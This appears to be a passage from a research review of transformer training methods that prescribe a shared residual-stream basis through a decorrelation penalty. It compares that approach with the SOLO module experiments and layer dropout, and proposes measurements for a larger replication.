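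To prescribe a basis, Oskin drew a random orthogonal matrix $B$ before training and added a penalty at each of the first six layers. The penalty expresses the normalized stream in the coordinates of $B$ and adds up the squared correlations between different coordinates:

$$\sum_{i\neq j}P_{ij}^2,\qquad P_{ij}=\frac{M_{ij}}{\sqrt{M_{ii}M_{jj}}},\qquad M=\mathbb E\big[(B^\top x)(B^\top x)^\top\big].$$

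Suppose the stream is two-dimensional, with mean zero, variance 3 along $(1,1)$ and variance 1 along $(1,-1)$. In the standard coordinates, $M$ has 2 on the diagonal and 1 off it, so the correlation is 0.5 and the penalty is $2\times0.5^2=0.5$. If the axes of $B$ lie along $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ instead, the penalty is zero.

The division in $P_{ij}$ matters because, if the penalty simply compared all the off-diagonal entries of $M$ with its total size, a model could lower it by making one direction enormous. Oskin tested for this by removing the five largest directions and measuring again. The off-diagonal part was still about four times smaller in the prescribed basis than in other bases.

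Seven of eight seeds produced usable models, which adopted the basis at all six layers. The off-diagonal part was 3 to 28 times smaller than in comparison bases. LAMBADA accuracy averaged 0.265, within the range of ordinary models. BLiMP averaged 0.796, just below their range of 0.800 to 0.808, and perplexity rose from 19.1 to 19.5. The seven models also had the inserted rotation and the two-part target, so the experiment doesn't show that training with the basis penalty alone would be as reliable.

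Like the ParityTransformer's fixed directions, a shared basis doesn't guarantee that each axis keeps the same meaning across layers. The penalty stays at zero if two axes of $B$ swap features between layers. A model could represent dogs on axis 7 at layer 2 and on axis 90 at layer 3, and the coordinates would be just as uncorrelated at both layers. An axis can also carry a mixture of features.

### A common basis or the output's basis

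Choosing a basis for the middle layers restricts the model less than forcing those layers onto the output directions. Rotating the residual stream and all the weights that use it leaves the computation unchanged, so a researcher can fix the basis without limiting the model much. The unembedding already gives the output directions a meaning, so a layer forced to use them must represent the answer early and has less room for intermediate results or for content that attention can mix safely.

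Other training experiments fit this distinction. *SOLO* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits transformers into modules that receive no gradients from one another. Each module learns to predict the next token through a small extra network followed by an output matrix. When all modules used a copy of the final unembedding, a two-module model with 2 billion parameters reached a perplexity of 21.57, compared with 20.93 for ordinary training.

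In a version with 40 million parameters, they gave each module a differently rotated copy, which raised perplexity by up to 13.3 even though rotation removes no information. A common basis helped even when it was arbitrary. With random matrices, which have no learned meaning, sharing one across all modules lowered perplexity by up to 12.0 compared with giving each module its own.

This seems to conflict with Oskin's result that an inserted rotation does almost no harm. The skip connection probably explains the difference. Oskin's rotation turns the entire stream, including everything the skip connection carries. In the experiment by Yin and colleagues, the skip connection carries the old directions forward unchanged, and each module has to translate them by adding vectors. The modules also have to learn this without gradients from later modules, so the harm might be smaller in ordinary training.

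When Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues applied layer dropout to every other layer, the models still worked well with middle layers missing but didn't get better at early exit. A layer can evidently learn to read the stream when a neighbouring layer is missing, even if the unembedding can't read it.

### What a larger replication should measure

Oskin, the paper's only author, tested one architecture with 125 million parameters on one training corpus. Ordinary training also failed unusually often in these experiments. In a study Oskin cites, about one run in ten diverged early for a model of the same size on the same corpus. Oskin deliberately used few of the usual stabilizing techniques. With a more stable training recipe, the inserted rotation might make little difference.

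The easiest next step, which requires no training, is to run direct logit attribution on the public LayerSkip models and the original Llama models, and compare participation ratios at each layer. If attention and the MLPs cancel each other far more after exit training, the hidden drawback also exists at 8 billion parameters. If they don't, the cancellation may be specific to Oskin's stronger penalty.

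In new experiments, researchers should train models with at least a billion parameters, run several seeds for each condition, and report every failure. They should compare ordinary training, an exit loss, an inserted rotation, and a prescribed basis with and without that rotation, all at equal compute. They should measure both perplexity and performance on multi-step problems such as those in GSM8K, where LayerSkip's performance dropped the most.

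To test whether any of this stabilizes features, the researchers would also have to track individual concepts across layers. They could measure drift against pseudo-concepts, then steer one layer with a direction estimated at another. If the model kept one frame, the transferred direction would work about as well as the layer's own.
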